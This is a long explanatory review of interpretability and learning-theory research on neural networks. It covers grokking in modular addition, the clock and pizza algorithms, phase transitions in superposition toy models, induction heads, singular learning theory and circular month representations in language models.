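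Nanda and colleagues showed that a weighted sum of these five cosine waves accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores across all combinations of a, b and c. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70 per cent. The algorithm also requires the neurons to affect the output through only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss, and removing only them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that blind guessing would give.

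### Progress before the jump

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for traces of it earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually before an abrupt change in performance. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the scores, so it falls as the algorithm starts to work. The excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed from the scores, so it rises as the network starts to depend on them.

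For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training examples and the key frequencies contributed nothing. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss started to fall, although the loss on new examples stayed flat. The network was building the algorithm while still relying on memorised answers. From pass 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised solution, and performance on new examples jumped only then. Tracking the final network's frequencies through training therefore showed 8,000 passes of steady change that did not appear in ordinary test scores.

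*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) gives similar evidence from simpler networks without attention. It describes networks trained on so many wrong labels that they got only 0.4 per cent of answers right. A clean network built from the offsets of the waves in their weights got 95.8 per cent right.

Progress measures are limited because, as Barez and colleagues note, researchers typically derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier snapshots. Nobody could have computed the restricted loss at pass 5,000 without knowing which five frequencies would matter, and Nanda and colleagues say that they can't predict when the jump will come. A related account by Varma and colleagues has done better on prediction. It explains grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one that achieves the same scores with smaller weights. According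 to Barez and colleagues, experiments confirmed two effects that this account predicted: ungrokking, in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on too little data, and semi-grokking, in which the delayed improvement stops partway.

### The physicists' route

Ziming Liu and other physicists at MIT had already approached the delay from the opposite direction in 2022, by asking what governs its length without first decoding the network. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, built an effective theory, which in physics means a simplified description that keeps a few important quantities and drops the rest. Their main toy model learned ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9. It added the vectors for the two numbers and passed the total to a decoder, a small network that produced the answer. Suppose the training examples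 include 6 + 8 but not 5 + 9. If the vectors satisfy

E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈

then the decoder receives the same input in both cases and correctly answers 14 both times. The four vectors form a parallelogram. The theory ignores the decoder and treats training as a force that closes the gap in every equation of this kind for which both sums are in the training set. With enough equations, the only solution is a row of evenly spaced vectors, and a network with such vectors can add any pair.

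The theory predicts an abrupt change in this toy model once training covers about 40 per cent of the 55 possible sums, and real networks changed at about the same point. It also predicts that more data shortens the wait, because the slowest gap closes faster. Real networks followed this trend, but the theory predicted the number of steps they took only roughly.

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) replaces the vectors with a single quantity, the weight norm. Liu's law that the delay is inversely proportional to weight decay comes from this account. Plotted against the norm, the training loss is L-shaped, because any sufficiently large norm lets the network fit its examples. The loss on new examples is U-shaped and lowest at the moderate norm towards which weight decay slowly pulls the network. This account is not specific to arithmetic. By starting with unusually large weights and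 using little data, the physicists produced grokking in networks that classified handwritten digits, judged film reviews and predicted a property of molecules.

The team measured the inverse law on a toy problem, in which a small network learned to imitate another from 100 examples. The law holds less exactly in modular arithmetic. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs at each of eight strengths of weight decay, with a modulus of 97. Raising the weight decay tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, cut the average time to generalise from 12,700 steps to 2,100, a factor of six instead of ten. Changes in the norms explain only part of the shortfall. No run generalised at a weight decay of 0.01 or 5. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), a fit to 297 runs gave a time proportional to the weight decay to the power −0.64 instead of −1. However, Kim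 (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derived the inverse law exactly for linear models and found that the delay in modular addition followed it.

The idea that a network has to reach a particular norm is more doubtful. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) describes runs in which the researchers held the norm fixed throughout training. The networks generalised at every norm, but the time they took grew exponentially with the norm, roughly doubling each time it rose by 10 per cent of the critical norm. Weight decay may not be essential either. The famous run by Power and colleagues used none, and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) presents a model in which the delay persists without it. However, the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained never generalised without some form of regularisation.

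Even a perfect law for the delay would reveal little about the algorithm, because the delay can follow the same law whether or not the network has learned to rotate anything. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression, which has no hidden layers in which to build angles. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) adds that the inverse law holds both for models that learn features and for models whose features never change.

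### Why angles?

A network could solve modular addition in many ways, so we need to explain why training keeps finding waves. Andrey Gromov showed in *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) that waves are at least sufficient. He gave a formula for the weights of a two-layer network that gets every sum right, and several training methods find approximately those weights.

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, went further and proved that the best solution must consist of waves. They define the best solution as the one with the largest margin, which is the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one on the hardest example, for a fixed total size of the weights. Earlier theory had shown that training with a very small penalty on large weights favours the largest margin, provided that it reaches the lowest possible total of loss and penalty.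 For a network with one hidden layer of at least 4(p − 1) neurons that square their inputs, Morwani and colleagues proved that in any solution with the largest margin, every neuron uses a single frequency and every frequency appears in at least one neuron.

In the modulo-7 table, using every frequency helps by increasing the right answer's lead. If the frequencies have to share a fixed total strength, that lead is 0.38 with one frequency, 0.80 with the first two and 1.17 with all three. Other solutions that aren't made of single waves also fit all the data, but with smaller leads.

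This result derives an algorithm's building blocks from a training objective, which few other results in interpretability do. But its conditions are narrow. Morwani and colleagues assume neurons that square their input, an unusual measure of weight size, and training on the complete table, which leaves no new examples to generalise to. For p = 113, their theorem would require all 56 frequencies, whereas the transformer had five. The theorem also describes the solution training should end at without explaining how training reaches it.

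Two later papers study the path that training takes. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) studied networks that start with tiny weights. In their approximation, most neurons stay dormant until one grows large enough to reduce the loss, and the rest then adjust to the remaining error. For modular addition with neurons that square their input, the method predicts that frequencies appear one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest coefficient. No one has yet proved in general that real training follows this approximation.

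In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed individual neurons in a two-layer network with p = 23. Every neuron starts with a random mixture of all 11 frequencies, which grow at different rates. The frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned between the input and output weights soon dominates, so the random initial weights determine which frequency each neuron specialises in. A single neuron's output is noisy, but neurons of the same frequency have evenly spread offsets, so most of the noise cancels when the network adds their outputs. They prove that, in the ideal case, the sum has a peak at a + b and two false peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the false peaks are at 6 and 3.

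He and colleagues also tested how much the choice of nonlinear function matters. They trained with ReLU neurons, then replaced the ReLU with other functions. Squaring and absolute value kept accuracy at 100 per cent, while cubing reduced it to chance. This supports the theory's use of squaring neurons, although the proofs also assume small starting weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) raises the deeper objection that He and colleagues describe the weights in terms of frequencies from the outset. Their analysis can therefore show which wave comes to dominate, but not why the weights form waves in the first place, which the paper tries to derive from the training data.

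### Clock or pizza?

The algorithm was less settled than the ablations had suggested. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two small transformers trained on addition modulo 59. They thought the first, which had ordinary attention, used the algorithm Nanda and colleagues had described, and they named this algorithm the clock. In the second, attention was fixed and could only average the two input vectors.

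The average of two points on a circle lies inside it, on a line through the centre. The direction of that line depends only on a + b, so a network can read off the answer by finding which slice of the circle the midpoint is in, as if the circle were a pizza. But the midpoint gets closer to the centre as the two points get further apart, which makes the slice harder to identify. The scores of the two algorithms therefore differ by one factor:

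clock: cos(w(a + b − c))  
pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

In the modulo-7 example with k = 1, the extra factor is 0.62 for 3 + 5 but only 0.22 for 0 + 3. In the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for 75 per cent. That network also needed several circles, because each circle was weak on different sums. It got 33 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91 per cent with three.

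If small changes in design produce different algorithms even for addition, there is less hope of finding universal circuits in larger models. Two papers from an overlapping group of researchers dispute that conclusion. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks, pizzas and networks without attention all carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each neuron responds to a group of answers that are close together on its own circle, and the right answer is the one the groups share.

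This account predicts how many frequencies a network will learn. McCracken and colleagues prove that randomly chosen frequencies give the right answer a comfortable lead once their number is proportional to the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, four frequencies are enough for an even chance that the right answer leads by at least 0.4 when the modulus is 113, and eight are enough for an even chance of a lead of 0.8 when the modulus is a hundred times larger. The number of frequencies in trained networks followed a logarithmic curve across a wide range of moduli. This would explain why the transformer had five frequencies rather than 56, since only networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn them all.

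Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then examined the inputs to the neurons in one of the clock networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. For each frequency, the points formed a filled disc, as in a pizza network, instead of the circle that a clock requires. They found the same pattern in hundreds of newly trained networks, across both kinds of attention. They conclude that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues define it, "does not occur naturally in practice".

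Much of the original explanation still holds. Both formulas contain cos(w(a + b − c)), and Nanda and colleagues attributed the trigonometry to the attention heads and neurons together, without requiring attention to finish it. The middle of the computation, where the network adds the angles, is still in dispute. The identifiability problem therefore arises even in a network with only 12,769 possible inputs. McCracken and colleagues describe a stronger example from a related task, combining permutations. One team extended the rotation algorithm to networks trained on this task, and a second team then studied networks trained under identical conditions and found a different mechanism.

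### How complete is complete?

Measured against the four tests, the three main results have different strengths.

| Test | The rotation algorithm | Fourier features from the margin | The weight-decay law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measurable quantity | Strength of each frequency, and the loss after removing it | Frequencies in each neuron's weights | Weight norm and steps to generalise |
| A simple law | A sum of five cosine waves | One frequency per neuron, and every frequency present | Delay inversely proportional to weight decay |
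| A derivation from lower-level facts | None in Nanda and colleagues' own work | A proof for squaring neurons and the complete table | Exact for linear models, partial for networks |
| A successful advance prediction | The effects of ablations, but not the time of the jump | The weights of networks trained to match the theory's assumptions | The direction of the effect, but not always its size |

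No single result passes all four tests for the same network. The rotation algorithm best explains the trained transformer, while the margin proof explains a simpler, related network. The logarithmic count of frequencies comes closest to connecting the two because it is a quantitative prediction about the internals of networks with attention, but it assumes that neurons have learned waves.

The explanation of the transformer is also incomplete. Of its 512 neurons, 79 did not closely fit a formula with a single frequency. The early work also did not explain how the neurons do the trigonometry. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues tried every possible input to establish that the neurons in a pizza network double the angle. This confirms the result but does not show how simple ReLU neurons achieve it. The paper explains the doubling as numerical integration,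 in which the neurons' outputs add up like the areas of thin strips under a curve.

Researchers can only partly explain why the transformer uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. In a two-layer network, He and colleagues can trace a neuron's frequency to its starting weights, but nobody has done the same for this transformer. To match what physicists can do with hydrogen, a theory would have to predict the five frequencies and the training pass at which the transformer generalises from its random starting weights and the 30 per cent of the table it was trained on.

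## Are sudden changes during training real phase transitions?

Researchers have seen several abrupt changes in networks, including grokking, and many call them phase transitions. Physicists use the term more strictly. For example, iron loses its magnetism when it is heated past 770 °C. Temperature is the controlling quantity, and magnetisation is the order parameter, a quantity that distinguishes the two phases because it is zero only in the hotter one. This transition is continuous because the magnetisation shrinks to zero without a jump. The melting of ice is a first-order transition because the density jumps.

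A phase transition also has to get sharper as the system grows. Suppose N particles settle together into one of two states, A or B, and B is lower in energy by δ per particle, in units of the thermal energy. The odds in favour of B are e^(Nδ) to 1. With 10 particles, raising δ from −0.1 to 0.1 raises the probability of B from 27 to 73 per cent. With 1,000 particles, the same change raises it from almost 0 to almost 100 per cent. Strictly, the probability jumps only in an infinite system, and Simon and colleagues list infinite width and depth as the corresponding limits for networks. A steep curve from a single network is therefore weak evidence of a phase transition.

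### Three fates of a feature

The clearest case is the toy model in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which Liu and colleagues later adapted to explain scaling. The network has to reconstruct a list of features from a compressed version, and the loss weights each feature's squared error by its importance.

The smallest version has two features and one dimension. Let each feature be active with probability p, at a strength drawn evenly from 0 to 1, and let the features have importance 1 and I. The network has three natural options, with these losses:

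- Drop the second feature: I(p/3 − p²/4)
- Drop the first and give the second its own dimension: p/3 − p²/4
- Store the two as arrows in opposite directions: (1 + I)p²/6

The network's best guess for a dropped feature is its average, so the error is the feature's variance. With opposite arrows, a simple form of superposition, the network makes errors only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². If the features are equally important and active 90 per cent of the time, dropping one gives an error of 0.098 and superposition gives 0.27. If they are active 10 per cent of the time, the errors are 0.031 and 0.003. The two errors are equal at p = 4/7, or about 57 per cent. When one feature is ten times as important as the other, they are equal at 16 per cent.

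Elhage and colleagues drew the result as a phase diagram, with the second feature's importance on one axis and sparsity on the other. When features are common, the diagram has two regions, which meet where the features are equally important. The network does not represent the second feature in one region and gives it its own dimension in the other. As features become rarer, a region of superposition opens between these two and widens. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each point of the diagram, and the results matched the calculation.

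Elhage and colleagues call the change first-order because the best weights jump at each boundary. The jump is perfectly sharp even with only two features, so it can't result from the system being large. It is sharp because the diagram shows the option with the lowest loss, and that option switches where the two lowest loss curves cross. Physicists see similar switches in small systems at absolute zero, where no thermal noise blurs them. The boundaries separate networks trained on different data, so they don't describe a change during one training run. Elhage and colleagues also call it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

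A version with many features comes closer to the physicists' definition. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the toy model on 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average, and varied the width. In narrow networks the features split into two groups, one with arrows of ordinary length and one with arrows close to zero, although nothing in the data distinguished them. The order parameter is the share of features that the network represents. It rises continuously with width and reaches 1 at a critical width proportional to

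E · log(n/E)

where n is the number of features and E the average number active at once. Doubling E from 50 to 100 raises the critical width by about 74 per cent. Above it, the loss falls as 1/width, the law that Liu and colleagues found in language models. Guo and colleagues say explicitly that the transition is sharp only in the limit of very many features. They also cite a hint from real models. Sarkar and Deka trained narrow networks to imitate a language model, and found that the loss got stuck at a floor when the width was below a critical value of the same form.

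### Induction heads

An induction head copies whatever followed the current token earlier in the text, using the output of another attention head in an earlier layer. The earlier head writes into each token's vector which token came before it. The induction head then attends to a token whose predecessor matches the current one, and raises that token's probability. A one-layer model can't do this because the induction head needs the earlier head's output. The pair also works on random sequences of tokens, so it follows a rule rather than relying on memorised phrases.

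Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured learning from context, or how much better a model predicts late tokens in a text than early ones, by comparing the loss on the 500th token with the loss on the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) until a model had seen about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens it had settled at about 0.4 nats, which means that the probability of the correct token was typically about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little learning from context.

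The opening of the first Harry Potter book shows the effect on single words. During the window, models got better at completing "The Dursleys", a name that had already appeared several times. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had come before "Dursley".

Two experiments suggest that induction heads cause the gain. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a head could look at the current and previous tokens together, which lets a one-layer model form an induction head. One-layer models then learned from context, and deeper ones did so earlier than before. When the team removed induction heads from small models without ordinary neurons, almost all learning from context disappeared. They did not remove heads from their largest models and had only 15 snapshots of each, so the evidence for those models is a correlation.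 Some other change, such as learning to combine layers at all, could have produced both the induction heads and the gain.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes the same coincidence on an artificial task, where the loss suddenly dropped almost to zero as the circuit formed. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) gives a partial theory of the timing. It proves that training in a simplified transformer stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the weights, and finds that three of those dimensions account for the induction head. The time until the head forms grows roughly with the square of the text's length.

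The order parameter could be the score Olsson and colleagues used to identify induction heads, which measures how strongly a head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The control parameter is harder to name. A physicist mapping the melting point of ice can hold the temperature fixed until the ice reaches equilibrium, but a training run passes each token count only once, without reaching equilibrium. In this respect, training is more like the freezing of supercooled water.

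### Jumps that come from the score

A smooth improvement can look sudden if the score is badly chosen. Suppose a test gives credit only for ten-token answers that are entirely correct. If errors are independent, the share of correct answers is the accuracy per token raised to the tenth power. As accuracy per token rises steadily from 70 to 98 per cent, the share of correct answers rises from 3 to 82 per cent, with most of the increase coming late. Halfway through, when accuracy per token is 84 per cent, the share is still only 17 per cent.

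This objection is serious for many reports of sudden new abilities, but less so for induction heads, because the bump appears in the loss itself, which has no pass/fail threshold. Olsson and colleagues also report that comparing other pairs of tokens doesn't change their conclusion. However, their score could hide later improvement in learning from context. The score stays steady at 0.4 nats after the window, but predictions for the 50th token keep getting better, which may make the same gap harder to maintain.

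Even a well-chosen metric can jump after a long, gradual build-up inside the network, as happened in grokking. A physicist would therefore ask whether some internal quantity also changes abruptly, and answering that requires a theory of which quantity to measure.

### Free energy

Singular learning theory, the work of the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, offers one. It covers models in which many weight settings compute the same function, as happens when a neuron's input and output weights can be rescaled. The theory is about Bayesian learning, which doesn't pick one setting of the weights but gives every setting a probability. After n training examples, that probability is proportional to the setting's initial probability times e^(−nL), where L is its average loss. Adding up the probabilities over a region of similar solutions and taking minus the logarithm gives the region's free energy, which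 is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here L is the loss at the best point in the region, log is the natural logarithm, and λ is the local learning coefficient, which measures the solution's complexity. The region with the lowest free energy holds most of the probability.

The coefficient λ describes how much room a solution has, with a smaller λ meaning more room. The volume of nearby weight settings with a loss within ε of the best is roughly proportional to ε^λ for small ε. For a single weight with loss w², the loss stays below ε over a width proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. For w⁴, which is flatter, λ = 1/4. A direction in which the loss doesn't change at all adds nothing to λ. Two weights that affect the loss only through their product therefore have λ = 1/2 when the target product isn't zero, compared with λ = 1 for two weights that each add their own squared term to the loss.

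After n examples, only settings with a loss within about 1/n of the best loss, L, still matter. They fill a volume of about (1/n)^λ, and each has a weight of about e^(−nL). Multiplying the volume by the weight and taking the negative logarithm gives the formula, nL + λ log n. In physics terms, nL is an energy and λ log n is a penalty for low entropy, meaning that the settings fill little volume.

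Take a simple solution with a loss of 0.10 and λ = 5, and a complex one with a loss of 0.09 and λ = 20. At 10,000 examples their free energies are 1,046 and 1,084, so the simple solution wins. At 20,000 they are 2,050 and 1,998, and the complex one wins. They are equal when

0.01 n = 15 log n

which gives n ≈ 14,400. The complex solution's share of the probability rises from 5 to 95 per cent within about 660 examples, under 5 per cent of the total. If both coefficients were ten times as large, the switch would come at about 182,000 examples and would still take only about 640, or 0.35 per cent of the total. Relative to its position, then, the switch sharpens as the solutions become more complex, much as a phase transition should.

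*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested the theory on six features in two dimensions. One solution arranges five arrows as a pentagon and leaves out the sixth feature, with a loss of 0.0687 and λ = 7. Another arranges all six as a hexagon, with a loss of 0.0482 and λ = 8.5. The hexagon's λ is 1.5 higher because it has three more parameters fixed, each of which adds 1/2. With the smaller terms that the short formula leaves out, the theory predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples. Chen and colleagues drew samples from the Bayesian distribution and saw the switch between 600 and 700.

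### Gradient descent is not Bayesian

Engineers don't train networks by Bayesian sampling, and Chen and colleagues never saw gradient descent go from the pentagon to the hexagon. They accept that transitions in Bayesian sampling and in gradient descent need not be connected, since a barrier of high loss between two solutions can stop gradient descent from moving between them. In the theory, transitions also occur as the number of examples changes, whereas in their training runs they occurred over time, with the same 1,000 examples throughout.

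They reply with a more modest hypothesis, that every transition in training has an underlying Bayesian transition, though the reverse need not hold. In their runs, the loss fell in steps, with plateaus at solutions from the same family of polygons, and the estimated λ rose as the loss fell. Their analysis supported the hypothesis for most of the transitions they saw and was inconclusive for two.

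Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, took λ to actual transformers. They estimated it by adding noise to the weights of a snapshot, holding them near their trained values, and recording how much the loss rose:

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss under noise − loss of the snapshot)

where β is larger when the noise is weaker. Each direction with a quadratic loss adds 1/2 to the estimate, just as each quadratic form of energy in a gas holds half a unit of thermal energy per particle.

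They followed a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights, and a transformer with about 50,000 weights that learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input. They marked a stage boundary wherever the curve of λ levelled off, and only then looked for changes inside the models.

| Stage | Language model | Regression model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicts from the current token alone (steps 0–900) | Predicts without using the examples (0–1,000) |
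| 2 | Learns common short phrases and starts to use word position (900–6,500) | Learns from the examples (1,000–40,000) |
| 3 | Forms the heads that record the previous token (6,500–8,500) | Gets worse on unusually large inputs (40,000–126,000) |
| 4 | Forms induction heads (8,500–17,000) | Continues to lose robustness as many weights collapse to zero (126,000–320,000) |
| 5 | No significant change found | No significant change found |

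The method's main advantage is that it doesn't require knowing the mechanism in advance. The progress measures for modular addition required the five frequencies of the finished network, whereas λ can be estimated for any snapshot. Training with other random seeds produced similar stages. But Hoogland and colleagues did not show that changes in λ cause changes in structure, and not all the stages fit the theory's usual account, in which a network reaches a lower loss by becoming more complex. λ fell in the language model's third stage, and Hoogland and colleagues call a full explanation of such stages an open problem. The heads of the induction circuit also started to connect during the second stage, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns.

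Estimates of λ need care because in theory λ is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training usually isn't at one. A true λ can't be negative, but Chen and colleagues got negative estimates for some solutions in the toy model unless they tuned the procedure further. The estimates still ranked the solutions correctly. *From Global to Local* (2025) checks such methods on networks whose exact λ follows from a theorem, but for more general weight settings, one step of the exact calculation becomes a bottleneck as models grow. Estimates for large language models therefore can't be checked against known values.

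### Measuring how a model responds

A single number for the whole network can show that something changed but not where. The research group Timaeus, which includes several of the same researchers, has turned to another idea from magnetism. A magnet's susceptibility is the change in its magnetisation per unit of a weak applied field. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define the susceptibility of part of a network in the same spirit. The "field" is a small change in the training data, such as slightly more computer code, and the response is the change in a quantity φ that belongs to one attention head:

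χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh

Here h is the share of new data, and ⟨φ⟩ is the average of φ under the kind of noise Hoogland and colleagues used. Baker and colleagues chose φ to be the rise in loss when only that head's weights vary.

Researchers can measure χ without retraining the network, because it equals minus the covariance between φ and the difference in loss on the new and old data, which they can estimate from the fluctuations of the unchanged system. Physicists use the same principle that a magnet whose magnetisation fluctuates strongly also responds strongly to a field. After the average is subtracted, a negative χ suggests that the head helps to predict a token, and a positive χ suggests that it works against that prediction.

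In a language model with 3 million weights, these measurements separated the heads of the induction circuit from the others. The distinction was subtle, with one pattern shared by nearly all texts accounting for 95 per cent of the variation in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how the responses develop over training. In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Gordon, Baker and colleagues measured 780,000 tokens in context in a model with 14 million weights and found 510 groups of tokens with similar responses, including exponents in formulas and the openings of sentences. About half matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in a related model, and the groups remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

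The most demanding test is to use susceptibilities in reverse. If they show how data affects structure, they should also show which data to change to get a particular structure. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used them to choose which tokens to emphasise in training, and could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of the induction circuit. They also trained small transformers to recognise balanced brackets. The networks could get perfect results on the training data either by checking that brackets nest properly or by counting them, although only the first method rejects ")(". Wang and Murfet used the theory to choose changes to the data, and these changed the proportion of networks that learned each method.

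These interventions could have failed, and they provide the best reply so far to the objection that gradient descent isn't Bayesian. Wang and Murfet still call the link between gradient descent and Bayesian learning a hypothesis. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points to the remaining gap, which is that a susceptibility describes an average over noisy copies of the current network, not what the network does when its training continues.

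### Do the changes sharpen?

Sharpening is the requirement that researchers test least often.

| Change | Controlling quantity | Order parameter | Does it sharpen with size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features in one dimension | Sparsity or importance | Length and direction of the second feature's arrow | Already exact with two features |
| Many features in a wide network | Width | Share of features represented | Yes, according to the theory of Guo and colleagues |
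| Pentagon to hexagon | Number of examples | Share of probability near each shape | The free energy formula suggests so |
| Induction heads | Tokens seen | Strength of attention to earlier matches | Unknown |
| Stages in small transformers | Training steps | Estimated λ | Hoogland and colleagues expect the opposite |

The strongest cases for a phase transition are therefore the ones furthest from ordinary training. Hoogland and colleagues expect changes in larger models to be more gradual. Gradual change could still consist of phase transitions, if a large model goes through many small ones at different times. Their combined effect would look smooth even if each was abrupt, as in the puzzles that Michaud and colleagues used to explain scaling laws.

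Induction heads would be a good test case because they form in models of every size with more than one layer. Researchers could train the same architecture at several sizes, save frequent snapshots between 2 and 6 billion training tokens, and measure the ratio of how long the heads take to form to how much training came before they started forming. If this is a phase transition, that ratio should shrink as the models grow. Olsson and colleagues had only 15 snapshots of each large model, which is too few to measure the ratio well enough to check this.

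## Has theory predicted what is found inside a model?

Theories of scaling and of phase transitions mostly predict the loss, or the point at which something changes. Predicting what researchers will find inside a trained model, such as the shape its activations trace out, is harder. It also matters whether the prediction came first, because theorists who already know the shape can choose assumptions that lead to it, perhaps without noticing. If they calculate the shape beforehand, they may find that the model doesn't have it.

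### Why the months form a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) reported that two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points on circles. The circles appeared in many layers, but not all. The explanation came later, in February 2026, when *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al.) derived such circles from a regularity in text.

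Their theory starts with word embeddings, an older and simpler kind of language model that gives each word one fixed vector. These models learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. For words i and j, the relevant number is approximately

log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words close together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate frequencies. The number is positive if the pair occurs more often than chance. Earlier work had shown that training takes each word's coordinates from the eigenvectors of the table of these numbers. An eigenvector is a list of values, one per word, that the table merely multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue.

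Suppose the entry for two months depends only on the gap d between them, so that January and March have the same entry as December and February. Call this entry C(d). Each row of the twelve-by-twelve table is then the row above shifted by one place, which mathematicians call a circulant table. Now apply the table to a wave that goes through k cycles a year, with the value cos(2πkj/12) for month j:

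Σ C(d) cos(2πk(j − d)/12) = λₖ cos(2πkj/12), where λₖ = Σ C(d) cos(2πkd/12)

Both sums run over d from 0 to 11. Expanding the left side produces sine terms, which cancel because a gap of d months in one direction around the year is a gap of 12 − d in the other. The result is the original wave multiplied by λₖ, so the wave is an eigenvector. The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue. With k = 1, month j therefore gets two coordinates proportional to cos(2πj/12) and sin(2πj/12), which space the twelve months evenly around a circle.

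Waves with more cycles are also present but weaker. If C halves with every month of distance, from 1 for a month with itself to 1/64 for months half a year apart, the eigenvalues for one, two and three cycles are 1.98, 0.98 and 0.61. A plot of the two strongest directions shows the circle, and the faster waves add ripples in further dimensions. The constant wave, k = 0, shifts all the months equally and doesn't affect the shape. These sines and cosines come from the statistics of the text, unlike those in networks trained on modular addition, which need them for their task.

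The same reasoning predicts an open, rippled curve for historical years, which don't form a cycle, and slow waves across the map for places. Karkada and colleagues compared the predictions with word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with the activations of Google's Gemma 2 2B, using the months, the years 1700 to 2020 and 48 US states. For the states, they also tested a third model, EmbeddingGemma. They estimated the constants for months and years from the text rather than from the shapes they wanted to explain, but they chose the constants for the states by eye.

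The theory correctly predicted the frequencies of the waves and their relative strengths, but usually not their absolute size. Karkada and colleagues attribute this error to a simplifying assumption that the table has no negative eigenvalues. The table for Wikipedia has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. Other errors occur where the symmetry fails. "May" is out of place in the word embeddings because it is also a verb. The curve for the years has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers more than other periods. Gemma splits years into digits, so it represents 1735 and 1835 too similarly.

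The theory also predicts two things that nobody had looked for. Plotting the years along any two of the main directions should give Lissajous curves, the looping figures made by plotting one sine wave against another. A weighted sum of the coordinates should also recover the year, with a squared error that shrinks in proportion to the number of directions included. Both predictions held in Wikipedia embeddings. These are predictions in the stricter sense, although the team derived and tested them in the same paper and only on the simplest models.

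The theory had to be extended to explain one result. When the team erased all information about which months occur together, the circle remained. They attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal, such as "ski", which goes with December, and "beach", which goes with August. Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, while number words were not.

### Does the model use the circle?

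A theory can predict how a model represents the months without predicting how the model calculates with them. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model represents the months in a circle, so it could find the answer by going halfway round. Instead it adds six to eight, the number for August, and converts the result, 14, to February. The waves it uses for the sum have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than a cycle of twelve.

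The ring of weekdays is misleading in a different way. Engels and colleagues noticed that mentioning an early hour moves a day's representation towards the previous day, and a late hour towards the next, as if the ring represented time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in the same Llama model. The shifts exist, but clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had similar effects. Pushing the activation along the ring barely changed the hour that the model predicted for a train, whereas pushing it in a direction off the ring changed the prediction by one to two hours.

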